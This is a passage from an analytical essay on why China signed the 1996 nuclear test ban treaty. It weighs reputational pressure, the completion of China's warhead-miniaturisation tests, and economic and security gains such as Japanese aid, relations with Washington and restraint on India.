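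How much China gave up by signing depends partly on what it wanted its weapons for. Johnston had argued in earlier work that Chinese strategists were moving towards "limited deterrence", the idea that China should be able to fight and control a limited nuclear war as well as retaliate against cities. This strategy requires more accurate and more varied weapons, which are harder to develop under a test ban. Hua (1998) thinks Johnston exaggerated the importance of this school and gave too little weight to China's limited money and technology and its changing foreign policy. If Hua is right, the ban blocked a strategy that China was not very likely to pursue.

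Falling behind in warhead design also did not necessarily make China less safe. A small nuclear force deters an attack if enough of it would survive to strike back, even if the attacker's warheads are much better. China could accept a permanent gap in test data and still have a working deterrent, so signing was less of a sacrifice than the gap in test counts suggests.

### Which material explanations Johnston rules out

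Political scientists who explain cooperation through bargaining would look for a reward or a threat. Olson (2012), in *Challenging the Predominant Modes of Thought*, another review of the book, describes Johnston's search for cases in which other countries used side payments or sanctions to get China to comply. Much of the evidence comes from anonymous interviews with officials between 1996 and 2001. Ambrosetti counts more than 120 interviews in all, with people from China, North America, Japan and Singapore.

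Johnston concludes that material inducements do not explain why China signed the test ban. *Coercive Engagement* agrees that the United States neither offered side payments nor used material coercion. The most useful inducement would probably have been help with computer simulation, but there are no firm signs that China had this technology, which counts against a secret deal to provide it. The claim that China faced no material coercion is weaker once other countries are included, because Japan had suspended part of its aid over the tests.

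Johnston also argues against the possibility that China signed in the hope of American goodwill, even without an offer. He points out that China fired missiles into the sea near Taiwan in 1995 and again in March 1996, which brought relations with Washington to their worst point in years. A government willing to give up nuclear tests to please the Americans could more easily have pleased them by not firing the missiles.

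Ambrosetti is not convinced by this comparison, because it treats China as a single actor with one plan. Another part of the military or the government may have pushed for the missile firings, which may have been meant for a domestic audience and could have followed a timetable unrelated to the test ban. This objection seems fair. The firings do show that China did not always put American approval first, but it could still have wanted some credit in Washington, perhaps even more so after the crisis.

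### "Responsible" powers and world trends

Johnston also relies on how Chinese officials explained the decision. They called China a "responsible" great power, and according to Ambrosetti's summary, its diplomats looked for compromises that would protect this image and spare China condemnation for holding out. According to CISAC's study of the negotiations, China also wanted to adapt to a world trend, and it suspended testing partly to make other countries more confident that it would sign on time.

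"Adapting to a trend" is an odd way to describe a decision made on security grounds. An official who thought the ban made China safer could say so, perhaps by pointing to India. The phrase suggests that the pressure came from outside and that China would fall behind if it resisted. It does not suggest that China had come to believe in the ban, which is why Johnston classifies the case as social influence rather than persuasion.

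American officials were also using the word "responsible" at the time to describe what they wanted from China. Johnston's 2003 chapter quotes William Perry, then the US defence secretary, who said in 1995 that engagement was a way to get China to act like a "responsible world power". When Sha defended China's conduct as responsible the following March, he was appealing to a standard that China's critics also used. Chinese diplomats may have begun to care about meeting that standard, or they may just have known which words would be well received in Geneva. We cannot tell which from their vocabulary alone.

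### What the theory predicts

The theory is easier to test against what China did. The table sets out roughly what each explanation would lead one to expect.

| | Standing | Tests completed | Economic and security gains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whose views matter to China | States it identifies with, even weak ones | Mainly its own weapons designers | States that can reward or harm it |
| When China gives way | When it is alone | When it has the data it needs | When the terms are good enough |
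| How China signs | Early and in public | At any time after the last test | Once the gains look likely |
| What China does afterwards | Seeks credit, and does little that earns none | Complies until designers need more tests | Complies while the gains last |

China did pay attention to weak states. Its statement in July addressed countries without nuclear weapons, and its president answered complaints from Central Asia. Ambrosetti's summary gives special weight to condemnation by non-Western states. A theory based on rewards would predict that China worried mainly about Washington and Tokyo. But Central Asian governments could also harm China's interests, because they shared a long border with it, so their protests are less useful than Brazil's remarks for telling the explanations apart.

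The negotiating record partly supports the idea that China gave way when it was isolated. China held firm on inspection votes, where other states shared its position, and it eventually dropped its unpopular demand that peaceful nuclear explosions be allowed. But that took more than two years, and China also gave way on national technical means and no first use, where other states sympathised with it.

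The timing of China's signature fits this explanation better. China could have waited weeks or months after the treaty opened and still met its 1996 deadline, but it signed on the first day and has continued to mention this. The Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty (CTBT)* (2010) notes that China was "among the first group of countries" to sign. In October 2025, 29 years later, the head of the treaty's organisation, Robert Floyd, praised China for signing on day one, though China had still not ratified the treaty. Global Times' *China safeguards intl nuclear disarmament and non-proliferation regime* (2025) reported that the foreign ministry responded by renewing its commitment to the disarmament and non-proliferation regime.

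Social influence can explain why China signed the treaty but has not ratified it. Once China had signed and stopped testing, it was no longer the exception among the nuclear-weapon states. The United States has not ratified either, so China shares the blame and would find American criticism the easiest to answer. But the gains explanation can also account for China's failure to ratify, since India stayed out of the treaty.

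The theory is weakest at explaining the timing of China's last test. If disapproval hurts a state more when it is more isolated, the pressure on China should have risen sharply in January 1996, when France stopped testing. China then carried out two more tests and announced the second one in advance. A defender of the theory can reply that the pressure was building and needed time to work, or that China weighed it against the value of each remaining test. The second reply is reasonable, but it means that when China stopped depended partly on the state of its weapons programme.

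### Does talk of image hide interests?

Ambrosetti's main objection is that Johnston separates material power from reputation too neatly. Officials with a good reputation may find it easier to get money and influence through the state, so standing has material effects even when nobody is thinking about them. Power also affects which states are condemned, because a strong state can organise criticism of a rival and discourage criticism of itself. On this view, showing that China feared disapproval does not show what trade, aid or security it stood to lose, or who was behind the disapproval.

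The interviews cannot fully answer this. Olson notes that Chinese security policy is very secret and that Johnston acknowledges how hard such research is. Anonymity probably made officials more candid, but it also stops readers from checking who they were. Diplomats are likely to be easier for a foreign scholar to meet than weapons designers, and it was diplomats who faced the criticism in Geneva. Some interviews took place years after China signed, when being a responsible power had become a flattering explanation for signing.

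Johnston can fairly reply that self-interest and social influence are compatible. His 2003 chapter describes social influence as a process in which a state calculates how its conduct will affect its status and acts accordingly. Evidence that Chinese leaders coldly weighed the harm from isolation would therefore support him. The important question is whether they valued status for itself or for the benefits it could bring.

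Johnston distinguishes status from a "portable" reputation, which a state can carry into other deals. A government that signs a treaty to look like a reliable partner expects others to trust it more in later deals, such as a loan or a trade agreement. If that was its motive, one should be able to identify the deals it had in mind and find it protecting the same reputation elsewhere. The search for side payments and the comparison with Taiwan are attempts to check this, and Johnston adds cases where criticism did not change China's position, such as the ban on landmines.

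The reply works well against the idea of a specific bargain, but less well against a vague hope that China's neighbours would fear it less and its trading partners would treat it more calmly. Chinese leaders could think isolation would be bad for business without having a particular deal in mind. Gill and Medeiros put great weight on foreign pressure, but they list both China's image and possible long-term security gains among the reasons for signing. The officials themselves quite possibly never separated concerns about image and security.

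*Coercive Engagement* gives another explanation that does not depend on China getting something in return for signing. It argues that the United States and its partners used "rhetorical coercion", holding a government to what it has already said in public until it has no respectable way to refuse. They could point to China's decades of calls for nuclear disarmament and to the 1996 deadline it had set itself. Gill and Medeiros likewise say that China was compelled to live up to its own disarmament rhetoric.

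This theory is narrower than Johnston's and would apply only where a state has already committed itself in public. It still requires the state to care about the opinion of something like the audience he describes, because a government indifferent to its critics can tolerate being called inconsistent. The theory also explains the signature better than it explains the moratorium. China's 1993 pledge did not oblige it to stop testing before the treaty took effect. Its critics wanted an immediate halt, which Austria had requested in March, and China agreed to one in July after conducting two more tests.

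## The case that China had finished the tests it needed

China carried out two nuclear tests in the summer of 1996, when it was the only country still testing. A simple explanation is that its weapons programme still needed them. Chinese weapons scientists had feared a test ban for ten years, and in 1986 they had persuaded the leadership to let them finish a smaller warhead before a ban came. On this view, China put up with the criticism while the work was unfinished and stopped testing once it was done, when it had little to lose by signing the treaty.

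This account relies mainly on Zhang's history of the programme, which draws on Chinese-language material that other historians had not analysed. Zhang trained as a nuclear physicist in Beijing and now works at Harvard. Ray (2015), in *Red China's "Capitalist Bomb"*, covers the 1980s through the history of China's neutron bomb, a weapon that kills mainly by radiation. Ray relies heavily on biographies of the scientists published from 2000 onwards, at least a decade after the events. The United States had recently accused China of stealing warhead designs, so the biographers had a reason to stress how much the Chinese had done themselves.

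### The pause and the warning of 1986

In December 1984 China carried out a test that its scientists considered a breakthrough for both the neutron bomb and smaller warheads. It did not test again for 30 months. Ray connects the pause with changes at home and abroad. Deng Xiaoping, China's leader, expected ten to fifteen years of peace and was moving money from the military to the civilian economy. General Zhang Aiping, who had championed the neutron bomb, retired in September 1985. The Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, declared a testing moratorium in July 1985 and then challenged the United States to agree to a ban.

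Gorbachev's offer alarmed the Chinese scientists because they knew how to make a smaller warhead in principle but had no finished design. Yu Min, who led the theoretical work, reported in 1986 that ten years of research on miniaturisation had not produced a usable weapon. Deng Jiaxian, a former director of the weapons academy, was dying of cancer that year. He called Yu and another scientist, Hu Side, to his hospital bed, and they wrote a report to the Communist Party's Central Committee. They warned that the other nuclear powers might soon no longer need to test, and that political pressure for a ban could then grow. They recommended that China test faster and finish its smaller warhead first.

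They used personal contacts to get the report straight to Deng Xiaoping, perhaps because their own institutions had lost influence. The Central Committee approved it and provided the money.

The scientists assumed that the big nuclear powers would become more willing to accept a ban once they had little left to learn from tests. Some scholars have since explained China's signature the same way.

The approval did not lead to a rush of tests. In June 1987 China carried out a large test, presumably for the warhead of the DF-5, its only intercontinental missile at the time, and in September 1988 it successfully tested a neutron bomb. But *Chinese Nuclear Testing and Warhead Development* (Medalia 1997), a study for the US Congress, found that China tested least often between 1981 and 1991. The pace picked up only in 1992, when other countries had begun to take a ban seriously.

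As far as anyone knows, China never deployed the neutron bomb. Ray describes it as part of a "technology reserve", meaning that China learned to build the weapon in case it needed one later. Zhao reports that Deng and other senior officials also cancelled two types of tactical warhead, because weapons that were easier to use did not suit a force meant only to deter. The tests China needed therefore depended partly on political decisions, and in the 1980s its leaders shortened the list.

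### Eleven tests for lighter warheads

In early 1989 a small group of weapons scientists began planning a new type of warhead. Between 1990 and 1996 China carried out 11 tests, which Ray thinks were mostly for this programme. The programme's chief engineer, Xue Bencheng, later compared the work to "climbing the precipice" and said it required delicate calculations on a tight budget.

Medalia explains that a lighter warhead lets a missile fly further, or lets a smaller missile fly just as far. A smaller missile fits on a smaller truck, which can cross more bridges and hide in more places. Crews had to raise and fuel China's early missiles before launch, so an enemy had a good chance of destroying them on the ground. China had few warheads and promised never to use them first, so it depended on some of them surviving an attack. Lighter warheads also made it easier to put several on one missile,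 or to add decoys that could confuse missile defences.

Zhang describes two advanced warheads that came out of this work. The figures in the table come from Zhang's book, as reported by Schneider (2026) in *Covert Nuclear Testing and the Enormous Increase in Chinese Nuclear Weapons Capability*. A kiloton is the force of 1,000 tons of TNT.

| | Larger warhead | Smaller warhead |
|---|---|---|
| When China tested it | 1992 | Between 1992 and 1996 |
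| Weight | 210 kg | 95 kg |
| Yield | 425 kilotons | 95 kilotons |
| Missile it was for | DF-31 | DF-41 |

Schneider, a former Pentagon official who wants the United States to test again, uses these figures to argue that China has caught up with it. But the figures are Zhang's, and Schneider gives page references for them. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2026) also used Zhang's work to update the yields in its table of Chinese forces. If Zhang is right, outsiders had underestimated the programme. One well-known earlier estimate put the weight of Chinese warheads developed by about 1990 at around 500 kilograms.

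The DF-31 and DF-41 are mobile, solid-fuel missiles, so their crews do not have to fuel them before launch. In 1997 Medalia gave their ranges as 8,000 and 12,000 kilometres. Neither was ready in 1996. Historians disagree somewhat about which warhead was for which missile, and China has never published the answer. Ray, writing ten years before Zhang, linked the 1990s tests to the DF-31, a longer-range version of it, and the JL-2, a related missile for submarines. Medalia cites a report that China planned to use nearly the same warhead on five missiles.

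The yields and locations that outsiders could measure fit a programme to develop new warheads. Medalia found that, among China's tests below about 100 kilotons, most of those between 1972 and 1992 were 10 kilotons or less, while most between 1993 and 1996 were well above 20. The location of the tests changed as well. Seven of the nine tests he counts for the 1990s were in the flat eastern part of the Lop Nor site, where analysts think China used vertical shafts. The United States mostly used such shafts to develop weapons, and kept horizontal tunnels for studying how radiation affects military equipment. China may not have divided its tests this way, since it had few of them and wanted to learn as much as possible from each.

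### The last six tests

China carried out six of the 11 tests between June 1994 and July 1996, about twice its average pace since 1964. It was hurrying by its own standards, although the United States had once carried out more than six tests in a single month. Medalia calls China's pace in these years well within the historical range, which is also true, because China never exceeded two tests in any one year of this period and had carried out three or four in a few earlier years.

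At the time, outsiders mostly had to guess what each test was for. The Los Angeles Times (1994) reported that the October 1994 test yielded between 40 and 150 kilotons, and that some specialists thought China wanted a better warhead for its submarines. Officials in Beijing told the paper only that China had to close a technological gap with the other nuclear powers. After the August 1995 test, The Independent reported that China was taking its last chance to show it could build smaller warheads, with several on each missile. It compared China with France, which was about to begin its own final series of tests.

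American intelligence had trouble establishing even how many tests China had conducted. *U.S. Intelligence on Russian and Chinese Nuclear Testing Activities, 1990-2000* (Richelson, 2006) summarises a CIA paper on a likely Chinese test in early September 1995 that is not in the usual count of 45. The CIA considered three explanations for it. An earlier paper had suggested that China might be planning to test a nuclear artillery shell that month.

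Zhang concludes that China used one of the 1996 tests, and several before it, to develop the 95-kilogram warhead. Xue, the chief engineer, called that 1996 test "a great spanning leap". If Zhang is right, China was still working on an important warhead in its last year of testing, and the summer tests were more than a show of defiance before the treaty.

### A deadline set before the work was done

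The Chinese government committed itself to a date while its scientists were still unsure they could meet it. That does not quite fit the simplest version of this explanation, in which the scientists finished and the government then agreed to stop.

In June 1993 Hu Side, who had co-written the 1986 warning, hosted the American delegation whose notes the Natural Resources Defense Council circulated. The Chinese scientists said they needed only a few more tests, for work on conventional explosives less likely to go off in an accident. They did not want to keep testing indefinitely, but could not say whether they would finish by 1996. In October the Chinese government nevertheless promised to work for a treaty no later than 1996.

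The scientists said the tests were for safety, while historians describe a programme to make warheads lighter. Both could be true, since a new warhead can be safer as well as lighter. But American laboratories were also citing safety to justify more tests of their own, so it was an easy reason to give American visitors.

Declassified American papers also suggest that the expected ban drove the testing schedule. In February 1993, according to Richelson's summaries, US intelligence reported that China planned to speed up its tests because of growing pressure for a ban in 1996. In September 1994 the CIA and the Pentagon's intelligence agency produced a joint paper titled *Racing Against a Comprehensive Test Ban*. A month later the CIA reported that the programme faced delays, and considered whether these might affect China's willingness to join the treaty. It considered the question again in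 July 1995. American analysts evidently thought that China's signature might depend on how the tests went. The US government has kept much of these papers secret, so the evidence behind the analysts' view is hard to judge.

China may not have carried out all the tests it had planned. According to the Wisconsin Project's *China’s Nuclear Ambition Grows*, American analysts expected one more test in 1995 after the August test, and perhaps two or three in 1996. By the usual count of 45 Chinese tests, there were no more in 1995 and two in 1996, one or two fewer than forecast. The analysts may have guessed too high. But if the reports that China cancelled a test in autumn 1995 are right, its scientists did without a test they had planned.

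The 1996 announcements are more informative. In June, China promised to stop after one more test, before it could have known whether that test would work. It then announced the moratorium on the day of the test, when its scientists could have had only early results. If stopping had depended on a successful result, the government would have been wise to wait a few weeks. Perhaps the scientists were confident, or the last test only checked a design they already trusted. The government may also have decided to accept whatever the scientists had by September.

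So the deadline shaped the test programme at least as much as the reverse. The scientists had asked in 1986 for time to prepare for a ban, and they got about ten years. That still helps to explain why China did not stop testing in 1994, or in January 1996 when France did, but it is weaker evidence that China would have refused to sign with the work unfinished.

### What could replace testing

Under the treaty, weapons scientists have to rely on computer simulation and on experiments that stop short of a nuclear explosion. They use simulations to calculate how a warhead should behave, then compare the results with data from past tests. The experiments include subcritical experiments and the use of powerful lasers to study fusion on a very small scale. Each kind of experiment checks part of the calculation, but none shows a whole warhead working.

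Simulation is most useful to a country that has already tested a lot. The physicist Richard Garwin, one of the American visitors in 1993, suggested training new designers by having them model old weapons and compare their predictions with the recorded results. The United States had about 1,000 tests of some 90 types of weapon to use for this. China stopped after 45 tests, many of which were of designs it no longer needed. A faster computer would not have made up for this shortage of test data, although China could have used its records more thoroughly.

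The Chinese scientists did not sound confident that they could manage without tests. They asked the Americans whether simulation could really guarantee that weapons would work, and how a laboratory could keep good designers if they had nothing to test. One scientist expected confidence in all warheads to decline under a ban, and saw this as an advantage because it would help lead to disarmament. The scientists also thought that nobody could turn laser fusion research into a weapon without nuclear tests.

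The institute that hosted the meeting already had about 1,000 staff and worked on numerical simulation and on how lasers affect materials. The Black Vault's *China* reproduces a CIA report of August 1994 on a Chinese computer, the Galaxy-II, and nuclear-related research, but so much is blacked out that readers can learn little from it about what China could do. In May 1993 the CIA had also examined which experiments China could carry out under a ban and how far it could trust its warheads. None of this is firm evidence that China could replace tests with simulation in 1996.

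How much weak simulation mattered depends on what China wanted to do. Garwin argued that a country with a small arsenal could keep it reliable by rebuilding its old designs when they wore out, even if each warhead lasted only ten years instead of thirty. The country would need good records and factories, and perhaps only modest computing. This was probably realistic for China, which had about 230 warheads. Designing a quite new warhead without a test was much harder, and weak simulation would have hurt China most there.

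### The dispute over stolen designs

In the Cox Report of 1999, a committee of the US House of Representatives accused China of stealing classified information on several American warheads and on every long-range ballistic missile the United States then deployed. The warheads included the W-88, which the committee called the most sophisticated in the American arsenal, and the W-70, a neutron bomb. The committee said China might also have obtained American computer codes for nuclear weapons.

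If the accusation is right, it would help explain how China could reach advanced designs with so few tests. Stolen computer codes could also have replaced some of the testing, which would have made a test ban easier for China to accept. But the committee said only that China "may have" acquired the codes.

According to Ray, the Information Office of China's State Council, the country's cabinet, said in a published reply that China had mastered neutron bomb design and then miniaturisation. The biographies Ray used likewise stress self-reliance and do not mention foreign designs. They are poor evidence against the charge, since the biographers knew about it and could hardly have confirmed it.

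Zhang largely doubts that China gained much from espionage. Schneider reports that Zhang considers the larger Chinese warhead about 80 percent as efficient as the W-88, and the smaller one about 90 percent as efficient as the W-76, another American missile warhead. Schneider thinks the similarity suggests that China copied the American designs and changed them to suit its needs. The comparison cannot settle the question, because designers who want a light warhead for a long-range missile face the same physics everywhere and could reach similar performance through theft or independent work.

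The programme's history slightly supports China's side. Chinese scientists ran into trouble with miniaturisation in the mid-1970s and still had no finished design in 1986, so any secrets they had by then had not solved the problem, though they could have received something more useful later. Even with a complete set of drawings, they would have had to build the weapon from their own materials in their own factories, and test it to find out whether it worked. The 11 tests of the 1990s are therefore consistent with either account.

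The quality of China's warhead designs matters more than their origin in explaining why it stopped testing. The American committee and the Chinese government disagreed about where China's knowledge came from, but both described a country that knew how to make modern, compact warheads. Each had a reason to exaggerate, since the committee was warning about lax security in American laboratories and the Chinese government was defending the reputation of its scientists. Zhang's figures are better evidence because they come from a study of individual tests, though he too lacked official Chinese data.

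### What China could not do in 1996

Even if the scientists had finished their programme by July 1996, that explains only why it was a convenient time to stop, not why China gave up all later tests. Weapons programmes do not usually end when a design works. China tested its neutron bomb in September 1988, and within months its scientists were planning the next warhead. If 1996 had been an ordinary end to a series, China would probably have paused as it did from 1985 to 1987, while a new group planned tests for the 2000s. It did not need a treaty, or even a public moratorium, to do that.

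China still had plenty to test. According to Schneider, Zhang says that China was also working on a lighter version of its larger warhead. China had not yet put more than one warhead on any missile. Writing a year after the last test, Medalia could not tell whether China's new warheads were light enough to do so, and cited an estimate that China was unlikely to manage it before about 2010. The lower warhead weights Zhang gives suggest that China was closer than Medalia could know. Zhang concludes in *Development of China’s Nuclear Warhead Miniaturization and Its Strategic Implications* (2025) that China has more options for missiles with several warheads than specialists had believed.

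China had also finished its warheads before the missiles meant to carry them. The DF-31 and DF-41 were still in development. American naval analysts were disappointed by China's only missile submarine and did not expect its successor until about 2005. If engineers later found that a missile could carry less than planned, or that a warhead had to withstand different stresses, scientists would have to adapt the warhead without a full nuclear test. The treaty still allowed them to test the missiles and the non-nuclear parts of the warheads.

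The scientists also could not know what their country would need in twenty years. The United States was developing missile defences, which might have required China to build different warheads. China's existing warheads would age, and the scientists who had learned from tests would retire. The safer explosives they had mentioned in 1993 may not have been ready. Any of these could have justified a 46th test, and the scientists' objections to the treaty suggest that they could imagine needing one.

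A defender of this explanation can reply that the remaining tests were useful but not essential. Medalia himself pointed out that if the warheads were slightly too heavy, China could use better fuel, build lighter missiles, or make the missiles accurate enough that a smaller explosion would suffice. Two tested warheads, one of 425 kilotons and one of 95, covered most of what a force meant for retaliation would need. According to American estimates that Zhao cites, China's arsenal grew from about 200 warheads in 2019 to 600 in 2025, without any declared test. This suggests that the designs China had by 1996 were enough for a much bigger force than it was planning then.

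The reply is convincing that China gave up little by signing in 1996. If it had signed in 1990, it would have had to build its mobile missiles around heavier warheads or design lighter ones without testing them. In 1996 it lost mainly the chance to improve on warheads that were already good, and it could still withdraw if it badly needed another test. But this doesn't fully explain why China signed a treaty with no end date. A moratorium alone would have let it keep its new warheads, satisfy much of the foreign criticism and test again whenever its scientists had something worth testing. China must have wanted something that a moratorium could not provide.

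## The case that signing brought economic and security gains

*The Minimum Means of Reprisal* (Lewis, 2004), a doctoral thesis on Chinese nuclear policy, argues that China signed because it saw value in the treaty itself. A moratorium would have restrained only China, while the treaty would also restrain the United States and Russia, and China hoped it would restrain India. A moratorium would also have spared China the on-site inspections it strongly disliked. Other writers point to money from Japan and better relations with the United States. The money is easier to measure, but it explains the signature less well, because Japan made its aid depend on an end to tests, which a moratorium would also have achieved.

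### Japan's grants and loans

Japan was China's largest donor. Under its 1992 aid charter, officials were to pay attention to whether a recipient was developing weapons of mass destruction. When China tested in May 1995, shortly after a conference had extended the NPT indefinitely, Japan announced a sharp cut in aid, as Down To Earth's *Chinese scrutability* (1995) reported. After the next test, in August, it froze new grants except for humanitarian aid and small local projects. According to the Ministry of Foreign Affairs of Japan's *Official Development Assistance (ODA)*, the freeze was to last until China made clear that it had stopped testing.

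Japan's new grants to China fell from 7.79 billion yen in the 1994 financial year to 480 million in 1995. The Japan Times' *Ikeda to inform China of resumed grant in aid* (1997) valued the suspended grants at 7 billion yen ($56.9 million) a year and called the freeze a "mainly symbolic protest". Grants were a small part of Japanese aid to China. Wakisaka Noriyuki's *Japanese Development Cooperation for China* puts the total for 1995 at $1,380 million, with $992 million in loans, $305 million in technical cooperation and $83 million in grants. The grant figure presumably includes projects that Japan had approved before the freeze.

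In late 1996, after China had stopped testing and signed the treaty, Japan and China began talks on about $5.3 billion in loans for 1996 to 1998. That was nearly $1.8 billion a year, about 31 times the suspended grants, but China had to repay the loans, so the comparison exaggerates the difference. In 1995 Japan charged 2.3 percent on most of its loans to China and allowed thirty years for repayment, including a ten-year grace period. If China would otherwise have borrowed at 5 percent, those terms were worth about a third of the amount lent, or roughly $600 million a year, which is still about ten times the value of the grants.

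Japan could have imposed harsher penalties. *Government Stooge or Public Advocate?* notes that it had frozen all new aid projects in 1989, after the killings around Tiananmen Square. When India and Pakistan tested in 1998, Japan froze both grants and new loans to them, according to the *Announcement by the Chief Cabinet Secretary on Discontinuation of Measures* (2001), published by Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs. But on the evening of the 1995 freeze, Japan's foreign minister, Kono Yohei, promised that loans to China would continue. Wakisaka explains that Japan had already pledged several years of loans, and that the foreign ministry needed three other ministries and agencies to agree before it could change them. Grants, by contrast, were decided each year. Western governments also showed little concern about the Chinese tests, so Japan had no wider sanctions to join.

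The loans were less secure than Kono suggested. Japanese experts had to visit China to prepare the next loan programme, but their visit stalled from the summer of 1995 until November 1996. Wakisaka considers the loans frozen in practice during this time, although the foreign ministry would not admit it. The largest opposition party wanted to stop all aid. Gill and Medeiros report that after the July 1996 test the Japanese government considered extending the ban to loans, but did not. Chinese officials therefore had some reason to fear losing much more than $57 million a year.

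Even so, China tested twice in the summer of 1996 while the grants were frozen and the experts' visit was on hold. It then met Japan's condition by declaring a moratorium, two months before it signed the treaty. Japan did not restore the grants until early 1997, because politicians in its governing party were angry about Taiwan and the Senkaku islands, which China and Japan both claim. The $5.3 billion loan package was also Japan's fourth to China since 1979, so China would probably have received something like it eventually. Japanese money may have helped persuade China to stop testing, but it does little to explain why China signed.

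### Relations with the United States

China had more to gain from Washington. Medeiros (2002), in *Integrating a Rising Power into Global Nonproliferation Regimes*, argues that stable relations with the United States had become crucial to China's economic plans because the United States supplied advanced technology and bought Chinese exports. The killings of 1989 and the missile firings near Taiwan still strained those relations, and signing the treaty was one way to show that the two countries could work together.

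Relations between China and the United States improved soon after the signing. In November 1996 Warren Christopher, the US secretary of state, visited Beijing, and the Los Angeles Times' *Christopher Upbeat About China Talks* reported that the two presidents seemed likely to announce an exchange of visits. China's defence minister went to Washington the next month. According to the U.S. Department of Defense's *12/9 DOD Background Briefing on Chi Haotian Visit*, the two sides agreed on several measures to build trust.

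It is hard to say how much the test ban contributed to these gains. Christopher's talks covered the spread of nuclear technology, human rights and trade, among other things. Before the presidents met in Washington in October 1997, the United States was pressing China to end its nuclear aid to Iran.

The Iran deal is also an example of the United States rewarding China for a specific promise. The United States offered to activate a nuclear cooperation agreement dormant since 1985, and China gave written assurances that it would provide Iran with no new nuclear assistance. Similarly, in 1991 and 1992 China promised to limit its missile exports in return for the lifting of American sanctions. Gill and Medeiros name the reward, the promise and the dates in both cases. Nobody has documented a similar exchange for the test ban, although one American offer comes close.

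### The offer of simulation technology

In October 1994 William Perry, the US defence secretary, went to Beijing partly to dissuade China from further tests. The visit was part of an effort to restore the military ties that the United States had cut in 1989. The Los Angeles Times' *U.S., China to Share Details of Military Plans* reported that he offered to help modernise China's air traffic control and to share computer technology that simulates nuclear tests. Perry described what he had offered more cautiously. "We discussed the possibility of exchanging information in that field," he told reporters, adding that this would have to be possible without compromising security.

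The Los Angeles Times' *China Plans 'a Few More' Nuclear Tests* (1994) also reported a senior Chinese official's reaction. He said China was interested, but he doubted that the idea was politically feasible, because states without nuclear weapons might see it as another form of proliferation. He also said China had already decided that it would not test after signing the treaty. If so, Washington had little need to offer anything in return for that decision. The official did ask for an American promise not to use nuclear weapons first, which he said would "certainly help in China's participation", but China signed without getting one.

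An opinion column in The Japan Times gives a stronger version of the story, in which Perry offered the technology in exchange for China's signature. The columnist was recalling a New York Times report, so this is second-hand. Gill and Medeiros discuss several American inducements to China in detail but do not mention this one.

Lewis also reports that French diplomats suspected the two countries had reached a private understanding before the talks began, because American protests against Chinese tests seemed half-hearted. But the French report that recorded this suspicion dates from December 1993, ten months before Perry's visit. A 1994 State Department memorandum suggests a more mundane reason for the weak protests. American officials thought they were "unlikely to persuade China not to conduct its next test", and planned to keep objecting mainly for consistency and to put the onus on China.

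China's weapons laboratories got American supercomputers. In October 1995 President Clinton relaxed export controls on powerful computers so broadly that the number of individual licences fell by almost 90 percent. A senator later told a U.S. Senate hearing that the Russian and Chinese nuclear weapons complexes had obtained some of the machines. These computers may have made it easier for Chinese designers to do without tests. But Clinton relaxed the controls for other countries too, including Russia, and there is no evidence that he did so to win China's signature.

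The public record therefore contains an American offer to discuss simulation, but no side payment. The offer slightly qualifies the claim in *Coercive Engagement* that Washington offered China nothing material.

### Why a small nuclear power might want a test ban

Lewis argues that China's leaders thought a small force was enough to deter an attack, however many weapons an enemy had. He cites the physicist Robert Oppenheimer, who predicted in 1953 that America's twenty-thousandth bomb would not offset the Soviet Union's two-thousandth in any deep strategic sense. A government that reasons this way gains little from improving its own warheads beyond a certain point. It still has to worry about what other countries might build, so a ban on testing by all countries can leave it better off.

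This reasoning is compatible with China's hurry to test before 1996. Lewis thinks that once China had warheads light enough for mobile missiles, further tests would have done less for its security than a ban that applied to everyone.

The United States and Russia had already stopped testing, so the treaty would mainly make it harder for them to start again. Without tests, they would struggle to develop new kinds of warhead. Lewis argues that China also took the treaty as a partial assurance that the United States was not preparing to fight and win a nuclear war. But Liu Huaqiu, a Chinese arms control expert, wrote that the treaty would have "more political than military significance". Shen Dingli, a Chinese academic, warned in 1994 that ending tests would not automatically end efforts to modernise nuclear weapons.

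The treaty also did not address some of China's main worries. Sun Xiangli, a physicist in the Chinese weapons complex, argued in *Implications of a Comprehensive Test Ban for China's Security Policy* (1997) that three things would be critical to easing China's concerns, none of which the test ban provided: deeper cuts in the largest arsenals, a promise by all nuclear states not to use nuclear weapons first, and continued respect for the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, which limited American and Russian missile defences.

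China could hope for a more direct benefit from restraints on India. *Chinese Perspectives on the South Asian Nuclear Tests* (Zou, 1999) describes Pakistan as the immediate target of India's defence strategy and China as the long-term one. Zou, a Chinese colonel who had served on the delegation in Geneva, notes that by 1994 India had twice flown a missile with a range of up to 2,500 kilometres. According to Lewis, a country needs tests to develop a hydrogen bomb, which can be far more powerful than a simple atomic bomb. China already had hydrogen bombs, so the ban would preserve its lead over India, though it would also preserve the American lead over China.

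China's interest in stopping the spread of nuclear weapons was selective; Medeiros says it had given direct and extensive help to Pakistan's weapons programme. That is consistent with this explanation, which assumes only that China wanted to hold back a rival. A bigger difficulty is that India had already refused to join the treaty when China signed. China's signature could still make an Indian test more awkward diplomatically, and India could no longer use China's absence as an excuse. India tested anyway in May 1998. It said one of the devices was thermonuclear, although Lewis finds this hard to reconcile with outside estimates of the explosive force.

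China also had an interest in preserving the NPT, which forbids most of its neighbours to acquire nuclear weapons. Gill and Medeiros say that the treaty's members agreed to extend it indefinitely in May 1995 largely because the nuclear powers had committed to disarmament efforts such as a test ban. The extension was already in place when China signed the ban, but if China had refused to sign, states without nuclear weapons could have complained that they had agreed to a permanent treaty on a false promise.

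### Adding up the gains and losses

The table sorts the alleged gains by what China had to do to get them.

| Alleged gain | What it depended on | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Japanese grants, about $57 million a year | Stopping tests | Japan set this condition |
| Japanese loans, about $5.3 billion over three years | Would probably have come anyway | Japan never cancelled its loans, but more tests might have delayed them |
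| Better relations with Washington | Would probably have come anyway | The talks were mostly about other disputes |
| American supercomputers | Came anyway | Washington had relaxed its export rules in 1995 |
| Less risk of new American and Russian warheads | Signing | The treaty could not take effect without China |
| More diplomatic pressure on India | Signing | India could have pointed to a Chinese refusal |
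| Indefinite extension of the NPT | Came before China signed | Signing helped to keep the promise behind it |
| Calmer surroundings for economic growth | Partly stopping tests, partly signing | China's neighbours wanted both |

But by signing, China gave up the chance to develop better warheads and accepted the possibility of inspections. Less obviously, as Lewis points out, China would find it harder to enlarge its arsenal from the plutonium and uranium it already had, because it could not test more efficient designs that use less of both.

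A sceptic can say that these gains are too small or too vague to explain the decision. China went without the grants for months while it continued testing. The security gains were uncertain, especially with India outside the treaty, and every other country would share them.

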